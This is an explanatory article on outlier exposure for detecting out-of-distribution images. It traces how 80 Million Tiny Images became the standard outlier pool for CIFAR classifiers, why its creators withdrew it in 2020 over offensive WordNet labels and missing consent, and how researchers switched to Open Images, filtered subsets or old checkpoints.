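# Large image collections as auxiliary outliers for outlier exposure, from 80 Million Tiny Images to its replacements

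## What is outlier exposure, and what does the pool of images do?

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Given a picture that belongs to none of them, it picks one anyway, often with high confidence. Outlier exposure is a training method that aims to lower this misplaced confidence. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed adding a large collection of unrelated pictures to the training data and teaching the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes for each of those pictures. Researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

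Images are in-distribution (ID) if they belong to the classifier's classes and are of the same kind as its training data. All other images are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers. The outliers used in training form the auxiliary pool, or simply the pool. The pool must stay separate from the test outliers because the test simulates real use, where nobody knows in advance which outliers will appear.

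### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images

A classifier with K classes first computes K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives K positive numbers that sum to one, with no probability left for "none of these". The exponential also turns a modest lead in logits into a high probability. With ten classes, a logit that is 3 above the other nine becomes a probability of 0.69, and a lead of 5 becomes 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of this overconfidence to the exponential's fast growth. Their network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

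Training on the known classes alone does not correct this. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks learns features that separate the two, but nothing in that training requires it to learn how a truck differs from a dog. If a dog shares some of the features that mark trucks, the network labels it a truck. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, argues that choosing a different score does not fix the problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits, not whether any of them does.

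There is also a geometrical reason. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They proved that, for almost any input, multiplying all its values by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and an input scaled up far enough stays in one of them. There the logits grow at different fixed rates, so the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit.

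The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit, but the paper also reports measurements on images. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The probability it gave its top class averaged 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), 0.825 on smoothed random noise, and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 different classes.

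### Abstaining below a threshold

Those figures are badly wrong as probabilities, but every kind of outlier averages less than 0.949, and that difference can be used to detect outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the probability of the top class as a confidence score. Whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold, and the classifier abstains or hands the image to a person when the score falls below it. A higher threshold stops more outliers but also rejects more legitimate images.

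Researchers evaluate such a detector by treating outliers as the "positives" it should find. In a test with 1,000 ID images and 200 outliers, the five-to-one ratio that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the true positive rate at a given threshold is the share of the 200 outliers that score below it, and the false positive rate is the share of the 1,000 ID images that do.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, which here means detecting 190 of the 200 outliers. In the 2018 experiments, outlier exposure cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 34.9% to 9.5%. In the imagined test, that is 95 false alarms instead of 349. Other papers treat ID images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers mistaken for ID images when 95% of ID images are correctly accepted.

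AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a fixed threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a random ID image. AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on how rare outliers are. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 190 outliers and raises 95 false alarms has a precision of 67%. If the test had only 20 outliers and the detector caught 19 of them with the same 95 false alarms, its precision would be 17%, although the detector is no worse. A detector that guesses has an AUPR of about the share of outliers in the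 test, which is one in six in the first example.

These measures can rank methods differently. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares ordinary outlier exposure with a new variant, RecOE, on 100 classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, with 800 other ImageNet classes as the pool. RecOE has a better FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%).

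Without special training, confidence thresholds do poorly on hard cases. Li and colleagues tested MSP and three related scores on 14 networks for ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the outliers.

### The training objective

Outlier exposure keeps the score and the threshold and changes the training. In the version for MSP, the classifier f minimises the sum of two averages:

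average over ID images (x, y) of [−log f_y(x)] + λ · average over pool images x′ of [H(U; f(x′))]

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y, so the first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy from U to the prediction, which is the mean of −log f_c(x′) over all K classes. λ is the weight of the second term. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on, with a separate set of validation outliers, so that classification accuracy barely fell and no test outlier influenced the choice.

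If a classifier with ten classes makes an even prediction on a pool image, each class has probability 0.1 and the outlier loss is ln 10, about 2.30, which is its minimum. If one class gets 0.99 and the other nine share the remaining 0.01 equally, the loss is about 6.1. Nearly all of that comes from those nine classes, which each have a probability of about 0.0011 and a negative logarithm of 6.8. A milder prediction, with 0.5 for one class and 0.5 spread evenly over the rest, gives a loss of 2.67. The loss therefore pushes strongly against extreme predictions and only weakly against moderate ones.

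In most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took an already trained classifier and trained it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with both terms. Training from scratch with both terms could give even better results. An earlier method had already applied the same penalty to synthetic images from a generative network. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used a large, varied collection of real images as outliers.

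### What the ideal classifier computes

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what a perfect learner with unlimited data would learn from outlier exposure, and how that depends on the pool of images.

Consider a single image x. Let p(x|ID) be the density of the ID data at x, which is roughly how common such an image is there, and p(x|pool) the density of the pool at the same point. The image contributes to the first term of the objective in proportion to p(x|ID), with its class label as the target. It contributes to the second in proportion to λ·p(x|pool), with the uniform distribution as the target. The share of its weight that comes from the ID side is

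p(ID|x) = p(x|ID) / (p(x|ID) + λ·p(x|pool))

The expected loss at x is then a cross-entropy against a blend: the true class probabilities with weight p(ID|x), and the uniform distribution with the remaining weight. Cross-entropy against a fixed target is smallest when the prediction equals the target, so the ideal classifier outputs, for each class,

p(ID|x) · p(class|x, ID) + (1 − p(ID|x)) / K

The paper's proof uses Lagrange multipliers to get the same formula. The MSP confidence is the value of this formula for the most likely class.

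Even with the same ID data, the ideal confidence for an image depends on the pool. Let λ = 1 and K = 10, let the ID density at the image be 1, and suppose that among ID images that look like this the most likely class is right with probability 0.9. If such images are rare in the first pool, with a density of 0.1, then p(ID|x) = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, and the ideal confidence is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09/10 ≈ 0.83. If they are common in the second pool, with a density of 4, then p(ID|x) = 1/5 = 0.2, and the ideal confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8/10 = 0.26. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would accept the image after training with the first pool and abstain after training with the second. With λ = 0.5, the value from the 2018 paper, the two confidences are 0.86 and 0.37, so the gap narrows but the decisions don't change.

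An image in the pool could be in-distribution, such as a cat when the classifier has a cat class. Training on many cat images as outliers would lower the classifier's confidence on real cats, which is a reason to remove images of the known classes from a pool before using it.

Under this formula, confidence can be low because p(ID|x) is low or because the class is unclear, and MSP does not distinguish these cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts the issuing country of one-euro coins, with poker chips as the pool. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for that side is 1/K for each country, the same as for a poker chip. No confidence threshold can separate the two, even though they look different.

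Other ways to train with a pool include adding an extra class for outliers and attaching a separate ID-or-outlier output to the same network. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that ideal versions of these methods depend on the same two quantities, p(ID|x) and the class probabilities, though they may combine them differently. In practice, outlier exposure and the alternatives performed about equally well. Over five combinations of ID data and pool, FPR95 (with ID images as positives) averaged 60.8% for plain classifiers, 19.5% for outlier exposure and between 18% and 20% for the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the extra class less competitive, but little of that difference remained under matched training conditions. The choice of loss seems to matter less than the number of papers about it would suggest, and much of the remaining choice is which pool to use.

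### Outliers that the pool does not contain

For an image absent from both the ID data and the pool, the formula for p(ID|x) divides zero by zero, so training sets no target and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. The network learns the difference between the ID data and this particular pool, and whether this helps with other outliers depends on how well it generalises. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the pool as a surrogate for real OOD data that is expected to give good performance on unseen outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that a large and diverse pool is used because outliers that fully represent those met in use are hard to find.

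Training on a narrow pool may not carry over to other kinds of images. Hein and colleagues, working at the same time as Hendrycks and colleagues, used a similar penalty with artificial noise as the pool. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise dropped from 0.825 to 0.100, the ideal value for ten classes. Its confidence also fell on house numbers, which were not in the pool, from 0.800 to 0.327. On CIFAR-100 images, it barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.761.

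Bitterwolf and colleagues tried the reverse, using house numbers as the pool for CIFAR-10. At a threshold that kept 95% of the ID images, only 0.03% of new house-number images were accepted as ID. Across seven other kinds of outlier, the average was 63.7%, hardly better than the roughly 66% for a plain classifier, calculated from the paper's figures. On uniform noise, the exposed classifier did worse than the plain one, accepting 92% of the images compared with 76%.

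A pool can also differ from the ID data in a trivial way unrelated to content. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that if the pool images were resized with a different method, a network can separate the two sets perfectly by the traces of resizing without getting any better at detecting other outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises a more general concern that when the pool and the ID data come from different datasets, the model tends to overfit the shift between them.

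Outlier exposure can still help a classifier reject images very different from the outliers it was trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a house-number classifier to ordinary photographs, which made it better at rejecting emojis. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra outlier class containing cups and skyscrapers. The network then identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

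Outlier exposure can also lower a model's confidence on images of the classes it was trained to recognize. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using a pool of 597 ImageNet classes. Exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new class, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes whose appearance had changed, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These results contrast with the negligible loss that Hendrycks and colleagues aimed for, and with Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where ordinary accuracy was 95.2% without exposure and 95.1% with exposure to a pool of web photographs.

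Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derived a bound on the detection error that shows how the pool affects it. Good training shrinks some terms of the bound towards zero, but one term remains. Many possible detectors fit the ID data and the pool equally well but differ on everything else, and the bound must cover the worst of them. Adding new kinds of outlier to the pool rules out some of these detectors, so the worst case either improves or stays the same. In a two-dimensional toy example, a detector trained with ten classes of outlier overfits those ten and misses others, while one trained with 1,000 does better.

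The theorem shows that adding new classes to a pool lowers an upper bound on the error, but the error itself may not fall. It applies only when the larger pool contains all of the smaller one, so collections that merely overlap, such as two sets of photographs gathered separately from the web, have to be compared by experiment.

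## Why did 80 Million Tiny Images become the standard pool?

Hendrycks and colleagues used a ten-year-old pool, 80 Million Tiny Images, for their CIFAR and house-number classifiers. Three computer vision researchers had collected it for a different purpose. It suited CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 unusually well because the images in both sets come from it.

### Building the collection

In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many pictures a computer needs to recognise things just by finding the most similar pictures in its collection and copying their labels. They expected the number to be huge, so each picture had to be small. To find out how small, they showed people photographs of 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, forests and highways, at several resolutions. With 32×32 colour images, people still named the right scene more than 80% of the time, a drop of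 only 7% from images with 64 times as many pixels.

They took their search terms from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They extracted all 75,846 non-abstract nouns and sent each to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista. Their software downloaded up to 3,000 images per noun and shrank each image to 32×32 pixels as it arrived. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. They removed blank images and duplicates under the same noun, which left 79,302,017.

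Published counts of the nouns differ. The 2008 paper gives 75,062, the number left after about 1% of the search terms returned nothing. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman gave 70,399 in *Tiny images*, a technical report from April 2007. Their 2020 statement withdrawing the collection gives 53,464, according to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). The 2008 count is consistent with the same paper's average of 1,056 images per noun, whereas 53,464 nouns would make the average about 1,483. By any of these counts, the collection covers far more kinds of things than a classifier with ten or 100 classes.

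Each image's only label was the noun used to search for it. Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 images by hand and found that label accuracy fell further down the search results, levelling off at about 44% after the hundredth image. Wrong labels don't directly harm outlier exposure, which trains the model toward the same uniform prediction on every pool image, but they make the pool harder to clean. Deleting everything labelled "cat" would leave the cats that turned up in searches for other words. Duplicates with different labels also stayed in, because they were hard to find in such a large collection.

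### CIFAR comes from the same images

In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) set out to give part of the collection reliable labels. Paid students each took a class and went through the pictures found by searching for its name and for narrower terms, such as "frigate" for ships. They kept an image only if it looked like a photograph and showed one prominent example of the class. Under their instructions, wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Krizhevsky then checked every label and removed near-duplicates. The result was CIFAR-10, with 6,000 images in each of ten classes. CIFAR-100, made the same way, has 600 images in each of 100 other classes.

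Krizhevsky had used the rest of the collection to help a CIFAR classifier before 2018. He improved recognition on CIFAR-10 by first training on about two million unlabelled tiny images, and pointed out that CIFAR-100 could supply negative examples for CIFAR-10.

Tiny Images matches CIFAR in image size, shrinking process and origin on the web. Using it as the pool therefore largely prevents the shortcut that Bitterwolf and colleagues described, in which a network separates the pool from the ID data by traces of resizing. The match is imperfect because the students chose clear photographs of single objects for CIFAR, whereas the pool also has drawings, cluttered scenes and pictures with no obvious subject. A network could lower its loss partly by learning that difference.

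The shared origin also meant that the raw pool contained CIFAR's training and test images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that appear in either CIFAR set, at most 120,000 pictures or 0.15% of the collection. They removed only those exact images, so other pictures of the same classes stayed in the pool, such as a photograph that a student had rejected because it showed two cats.

These leftovers should barely reduce the classifier's confidence on its own classes, because the pool is so varied. Suppose that cats make up one in ten CIFAR-10 images but one in a thousand pool images, and that they look alike in both. By the formula for the ideal classifier, with λ = 0.5, the ID share for a cat picture is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 0.995. If one in ten pool images were a cat, the share would be about 0.67. These proportions are invented, but they show why light cleaning can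 be enough for a huge mixed collection when it might not be for a small one.

### The 2018 results

For the CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used a 40-layer Wide ResNet, an image network with extra-wide layers. They trained it normally for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten, starting with a learning rate 100 times lower than the initial one. They tested it on eight kinds of outlier and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with outliers as the positives.

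| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, MSP alone | CIFAR-10, with exposure | CIFAR-100, MSP alone | CIFAR-100, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 0.7 | 54.3 | 12.1 |
| Rademacher noise (each value is −1 or 1) | 47.6 | 0.5 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 16.2 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 12.1 |
| Textures | 42.8 | 12.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.8 | 4.8 | 69.3 | 42.9 |
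| Scenes (Places365) | 47.5 | 17.3 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 38.7 | 12.1 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| The other CIFAR set | 43.5 | 28.0 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Mean | 34.9 | 9.5 | 62.7 | 38.5 |

Later papers had to beat these means, which somewhat overstate the method's performance because three of the eight outlier types are artificial patterns that an exposed CIFAR-10 classifier rejects almost perfectly. Over the five sets of real pictures, the average false-alarm rate falls from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10, and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100. These are still large improvements, but a CIFAR-100 classifier that raises a false alarm on about half of its legitimate images is not much use.

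The last row before the mean is the hardest test, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 resemble each other in subject as well as format. When CIFAR-10 images were the test outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure made almost no difference. AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%, and AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%.

Training with the pool from the start lowered the mean FPR95 for CIFAR-10 further, to 6.2%, and cut the ordinary classification error to 4.3%, compared with 5.2% for the plain network and 5.3% for the fine-tuned one. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred fine-tuning for most experiments because it took less time and sometimes less memory. Exposure also worked when the All Convolutional Network replaced the Wide ResNet, lowering the mean FPR95 from 28.4% to 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.5% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100.

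The resolution of Tiny Images was too low for the experiments on larger photographs, so those used ImageNet-22K (the full ImageNet collection) without the ImageNet-1K images as the outlier pool.

### What the experiments showed about choosing a pool

Fine-tuning was so short that the experiments often used only about 1% of the collection, roughly 800,000 images. Even 50,000 images, less than 0.1% of the collection, gave nearly the same detection performance.

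More varied outlier pools improved detection. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with small outlier pools made from CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes hardly improved it. The full Tiny Images pool reached 90.5% in the main experiments, compared with 59.2% without outlier exposure.

They took this as evidence that diversity matters and not just size. The series alone doesn't quite establish that, since each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so a pool with more classes would normally have more images too. Another of their results is more convincing. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its pool was CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, as many as the sample of Tiny Images that had worked almost as well as the whole collection. The images in both pools have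 the same format and origin, so the obvious difference is that CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of object while the sample covers thousands.

Artificial outliers were a poor substitute for real pictures. When Hendrycks and colleagues made a pool by adding noise to the training images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. They also tested an earlier method by Lee and colleagues (2018), which applied the same penalty to synthetic images. These images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained alongside the classifier to produce images near the boundary of the known classes.

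| Mean FPR95 (%) | MSP alone | With GAN images | With GAN images, then Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

The GAN images raised AUROC slightly for CIFAR-10, from 88.1% to 89.6%, but the real images raised it to 97.2%. Two features of this comparison favour the real images. The network in the last column had already trained with the GAN, so it had both kinds of outlier. Also, Lee and colleagues tuned their method separately for each kind of test outlier, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues ran it with default settings and a single network for all of them. The latter is the fairer test of unknown outliers, but the GAN method's published results came from separate tuning. Still, neither point easily explains a gap of 25 percentage points in FPR95 on CIFAR-10.

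The pool did not have to resemble the test outliers. Exposure to Tiny Images improved even a classifier of handwritten digits, raising its AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. A pool close to the ID data did help. The clearest evidence comes from the text experiments, which used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. Unless Hendrycks and colleagues first processed those sentences to look more like the ID text, the network could pick them out by superficial cues and became a weaker detector. Tiny Images was already close to CIFAR without such processing.

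Auxiliary outliers can also be too close to the in-distribution data. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network, it got better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise. The network may learn something from easy outliers that it doesn't learn from hard ones.

The experiments also did not identify one collection as the best. In one text task, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%. The paper includes no comparable test of Tiny Images against another large photograph collection, so it shows that Tiny Images was a good pool for CIFAR, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

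### From one paper to a convention

Later methods changed the score or the training procedure but kept the pool. Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced energy-based fine-tuning, which replaces MSP with a score computed from all the logits and uses the pool to push the scores of ID images and outliers apart. Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed NTOM and ATOM, which search the pool for the outliers most informative for the current network. ATOM also alters these outliers slightly to make them harder to detect. Both groups used Tiny Images with CIFAR classifiers. The collection's size was useful to Chen and colleagues because methods that select their outliers benefit from having many to choose from.

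Researchers also used the pool for a related problem, one-class anomaly detection, in which the training data show one kind of thing, without further labels, and the detector must flag everything else. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, one class counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies, and researchers average the results over all ten choices of normal class. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) used Tiny Images without the CIFAR images as the pool, following a setup that Hendrycks and three co-authors had used in 2019. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal class from the pool, and it reached an average AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 90.1% for the best method in their comparison that used no outliers.

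On CIFAR-10, the classifier was already competitive with methods that use no outliers when it had only 128 pool images. This is surprising because even a few thousand random pictures cannot represent everything outside the normal class, and the usual advice was to learn a tight boundary around that class instead. Ruff and colleagues suggest that so few images can work because each one contains informative features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. In support of this, they found that performance dropped quickly when they removed fine detail by blurring the pool images.

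The CIFAR-10 version of this test has a weakness, because the outlier data must have included examples of the anomaly classes. Ruff and colleagues write that there were none, but they had removed only the CIFAR images themselves, and a collection built from searches for every concrete noun would still have had other pictures of dogs and ships. When ships are the normal class, a dog in the pool is an example of what the detector will later have to find. A further experiment avoids the problem by drawing the pool from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. Even a pool with a single class gave good results there. A network trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was a competitive automobile detector, though the test had no beavers in it. Leaked anomaly classes may therefore have raised the CIFAR-10 score, but they cannot fully explain it.

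In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) kept the 2019 setup, which by then they described as common in the literature, and tried even fewer outliers. On a similar one-class test with ImageNet photographs, where the outliers were other ImageNet images, 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier methods, and one well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%. However, random photographs were not very informative as outliers for spotting faults in manufactured parts, where a defective screw looks almost the same as a good one.

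Researchers probably kept using 80 Million Tiny Images because it matched CIFAR without any extra work and made new results comparable with old ones. Its size cannot be the reason if a few hundred or a few tens of thousands of images are enough. Even with the same pool, such comparisons were fragile. The 2019 paper had reported an AUROC of 87.3% on the CIFAR-10 test for a classifier with the focal loss, a variant of the ordinary classification loss. When Ruff and colleagues retested it, they got 95.8%. They could not determine the cause because the code for the earlier experiment was not public, but they suspected a difference in how many normal images and outliers went into each training batch. If a detail like that can change a result by more than eight points, an author who also switches to a different pool has little chance of showing that a new method caused an improvement. The code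 for the original outlier exposure experiments, by contrast, was public, so the easiest way to make a fair comparison was to run it with the pool it was written for.

Published checkpoints, which are files of a network's trained weights, also tied the field to Tiny Images. If someone has fine-tuned a classifier on the collection and released the weights, other researchers can test a new score on that classifier or use it as a baseline without downloading a pool, but their results still depend on Tiny Images. The weights remained usable after the creators took the collection offline in 2020.

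## Why was the dataset withdrawn, and what did researchers do next?

In June 2020, Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the privacy company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, released an audit of the large photograph collections used in computer vision. By the end of the month, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had taken it offline permanently. Researchers who used it for outlier exposure had to decide whether to switch to another dataset, keep using part of it or continue using all of it.

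### What the audit found

The offensive labels came from WordNet, which includes slurs. Torralba and colleagues had sent every non-abstract noun in it to the search engines, so each slur became a category filled with whatever pictures came back. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) counted the images under a selection of offensive nouns and printed examples. They also released a file giving the number of images for each of 75,846 nouns. One racist slur had nearly 2,000, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, which also lists "child molester" and "rape suspect" among the labels. Some of the pictures were ordinary. The Register published a pixelated screenshot of images filed under a misogynistic slur, including one of a mother holding her baby with Santa.

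The audit's detailed measurements are of ImageNet-1K, not Tiny Images. Prabhu and Birhane ran face and nudity detection software on the ImageNet photographs, then checked suspicious classes by hand. They found people in 83,436 images and confirmed 62 as misogynistic, including some taken up women's skirts. The audit reports such photographs in ImageNet, though VentureBeat attributes them to Tiny Images.

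Prabhu and Birhane write that their main concern was consent, more than the categories or what the pictures showed. In a table of large collections, they list how many images in each were used with the subjects' consent, and the figure for Tiny Images is zero. That figure is based on the fact that the images were downloaded automatically, not on a survey of the people in them. Torralba and colleagues, who built the collection, had estimated that 23% of its images contain people, or about 18 million pictures.

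The auditors wanted the collection's creators to delete its offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do after judging 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. They did not ask the creators to withdraw the whole collection, and they wanted large collections to stay open so that outsiders could audit them.

### The creators' decision

Torralba first told The Register that the lab had taken the collection offline to remove the offending images and categories, which was close to what the auditors had asked for. He said the lab had not known about the images and should have screened them by hand. In a statement posted on 29 June 2020 and reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), he, Fergus and Freeman then announced that the collection would not return. They apologised, traced the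 problem to the automatic use of WordNet nouns, and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete any downloaded copies.

The dataset's creators said they did not repair it because there were too many images and because people can find it hard to see what a 32×32-pixel image shows. They added that even if someone managed to inspect every image, that would not guarantee the removal of every offensive one.

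Checking every image by hand would have been impractical. At one second per image, looking through 79.3 million images would take about 22,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work. The images' small size is also an obstacle. People could usually name the scene in the creators' 2008 experiment, but spotting an offensive detail is harder than telling a kitchen from a forest. Deleting the worst categories would have been quick, but search results are unreliable, so offensive pictures could also have been filed under harmless nouns.

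The labels are harder to excuse, because a person who spends three seconds on each of the 75,846 nouns can read the whole list in under two weeks. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a discussion of common errors in the field, describes the offensive categories as unavoidable with this way of collecting images, but the ImageNet team later reviewed its categories of people.

### Why a method that ignores labels was affected

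Outlier exposure ignores the dataset's noun labels, so the classifier cannot learn to attach a slur to a person. The labels still drew most of the criticism, because they are easy to search, count and print, and because researchers had also used the collection for ordinary recognition. The Next Web warned that a network trained on the labels for that purpose might repeat them.

The slurs also affect very few of the images that outlier exposure uses. Hendrycks and colleagues often used about 800,000 images. If 2,000 of the 79.3 million images in the full dataset carry a particular slur, a random sample of that size contains around 20 of them. Deleting that category would almost certainly have made no measurable difference to the detector.

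Training without the labels does not resolve the problem of consent. If 23% of the images contain people, the same sample contains about 184,000 pictures of people, who had not agreed to this use. The labels were also the search terms used to collect the images, so removing them does not remove the photographs found by searching for a slur.

It is less clear how much a thumbnail can harm the person in it. Prabhu and Birhane used reverse image search engines to match people in ImageNet photographs to their real identities, but they report no such test on Tiny Images, and a 32×32 face must be much harder to match. However, according to its documentation, which survives in Fergus, Torralba and Freeman's *Tiny Images Dataset*, the full download also contains a metadata file with each image's file name, the search engine that found it and a web address for the thumbnail. Many of those addresses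 have probably stopped working, but they are a reason not to treat the collection as anonymous.

### How researchers responded

Some researchers switched to another outlier dataset and kept Tiny Images only for comparison. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) built a CIFAR classifier whose confidence on an outlier has a guaranteed upper limit, even if someone slightly alters the pixels to fool it. They write that they could have used Tiny Images, as earlier work had, but they chose Open Images, a collection of millions of web photographs, because of the concerns about offensive labels, although they didn't use the outlier images' labels. They also retrained three earlier methods on Open Images so that the main comparison would use the same outlier dataset throughout.

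They put results with Tiny Images in an appendix, for a fair comparison with prior work. The comparison also showed a drawback of switching, since every method had trouble telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with Open Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues, a group that included all three of these researchers, took the same approach in 2022. The main results no longer depend on the withdrawn collection, but producing the appendix still requires a copy of it or a network already trained on it.

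Researchers who switch to Open Images or ImageNet comply with the Tiny Images creators' request to stop using that dataset and avoid its slurs, but the switch does little to address the objection about consent. Prabhu and Birhane's table lists zero consensual images for both replacements as well. In Open Images, they found photographs of children taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and confirmed with an uploader that there had been no consent. They argue that the Creative Commons licences behind such collections settle copyright, but not whether the person in the picture agreed. ImageNet's creators have at least removed more than 600,000 images in potentially offensive categories, in 2019, and blurred the faces of people who appear incidentally, in 2021, according to *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022).

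Other researchers used 300K Random Images, a filtered subset of Tiny Images that Hendrycks and colleagues released. It has the same format as CIFAR and works with existing code. It also weakens one of the creators' two reasons for the withdrawal, the size of the collection, since viewing 300,000 images for one second each takes about 83 hours. Using fewer images may not hurt detection much, because 50,000 had worked nearly as well as the whole collection in 2018. But the images still come from the withdrawn collection, so it is debatable whether using them respects the creators' request to stop using it.

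Still others kept using the full collection, as Liznerski and colleagues did in 2022 for one-class anomaly detection on CIFAR-10. This makes results comparable with earlier ones, but it goes against the wording of the request, which has no exception for unlabelled use or for such comparisons.

As long as outlier exposure remains a standard baseline, even researchers whose own method needs no outlier pool will need one for comparisons, or a checkpoint that someone else trained with one. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classifier while it is in use, treating incoming images with low confidence as outliers to learn from, to avoid the mismatch between training outliers and the ones a classifier later meets. Its comparison on CIFAR still includes outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning, both of which depend on auxiliary outliers. On CIFAR-100, with ID images as the positives,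 AUTO's FPR95 was 11.9%, against 58.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure was slightly ahead, at 6.0% against 6.5%. AUTO had the advantage of learning from the test images themselves, half of which were outliers.

Prabhu and Birhane compare models trained on such data to jewellery made with blood diamonds, where the wrong done in obtaining the material stays with the product. On that view, using an old checkpoint would still be objectionable, even if it was trained before June 2020. A more practical argument against discarding old checkpoints is that they have already been trained on the pictures, so deleting the weights doesn't protect the people pictured unless it also reduces demand for the collection.

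### Copies that stayed in circulation

The creators closed their website but could not recall existing copies. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, still lists all 79,302,017 images along with the metadata and the index of nouns. One ten-day record on the site shows a single download, which ran for two and a half hours at 47 megabytes per second, enough to transfer the complete package of about 426 gigabytes. The site also has a second copy, *Tiny Images Dataset* (2020).

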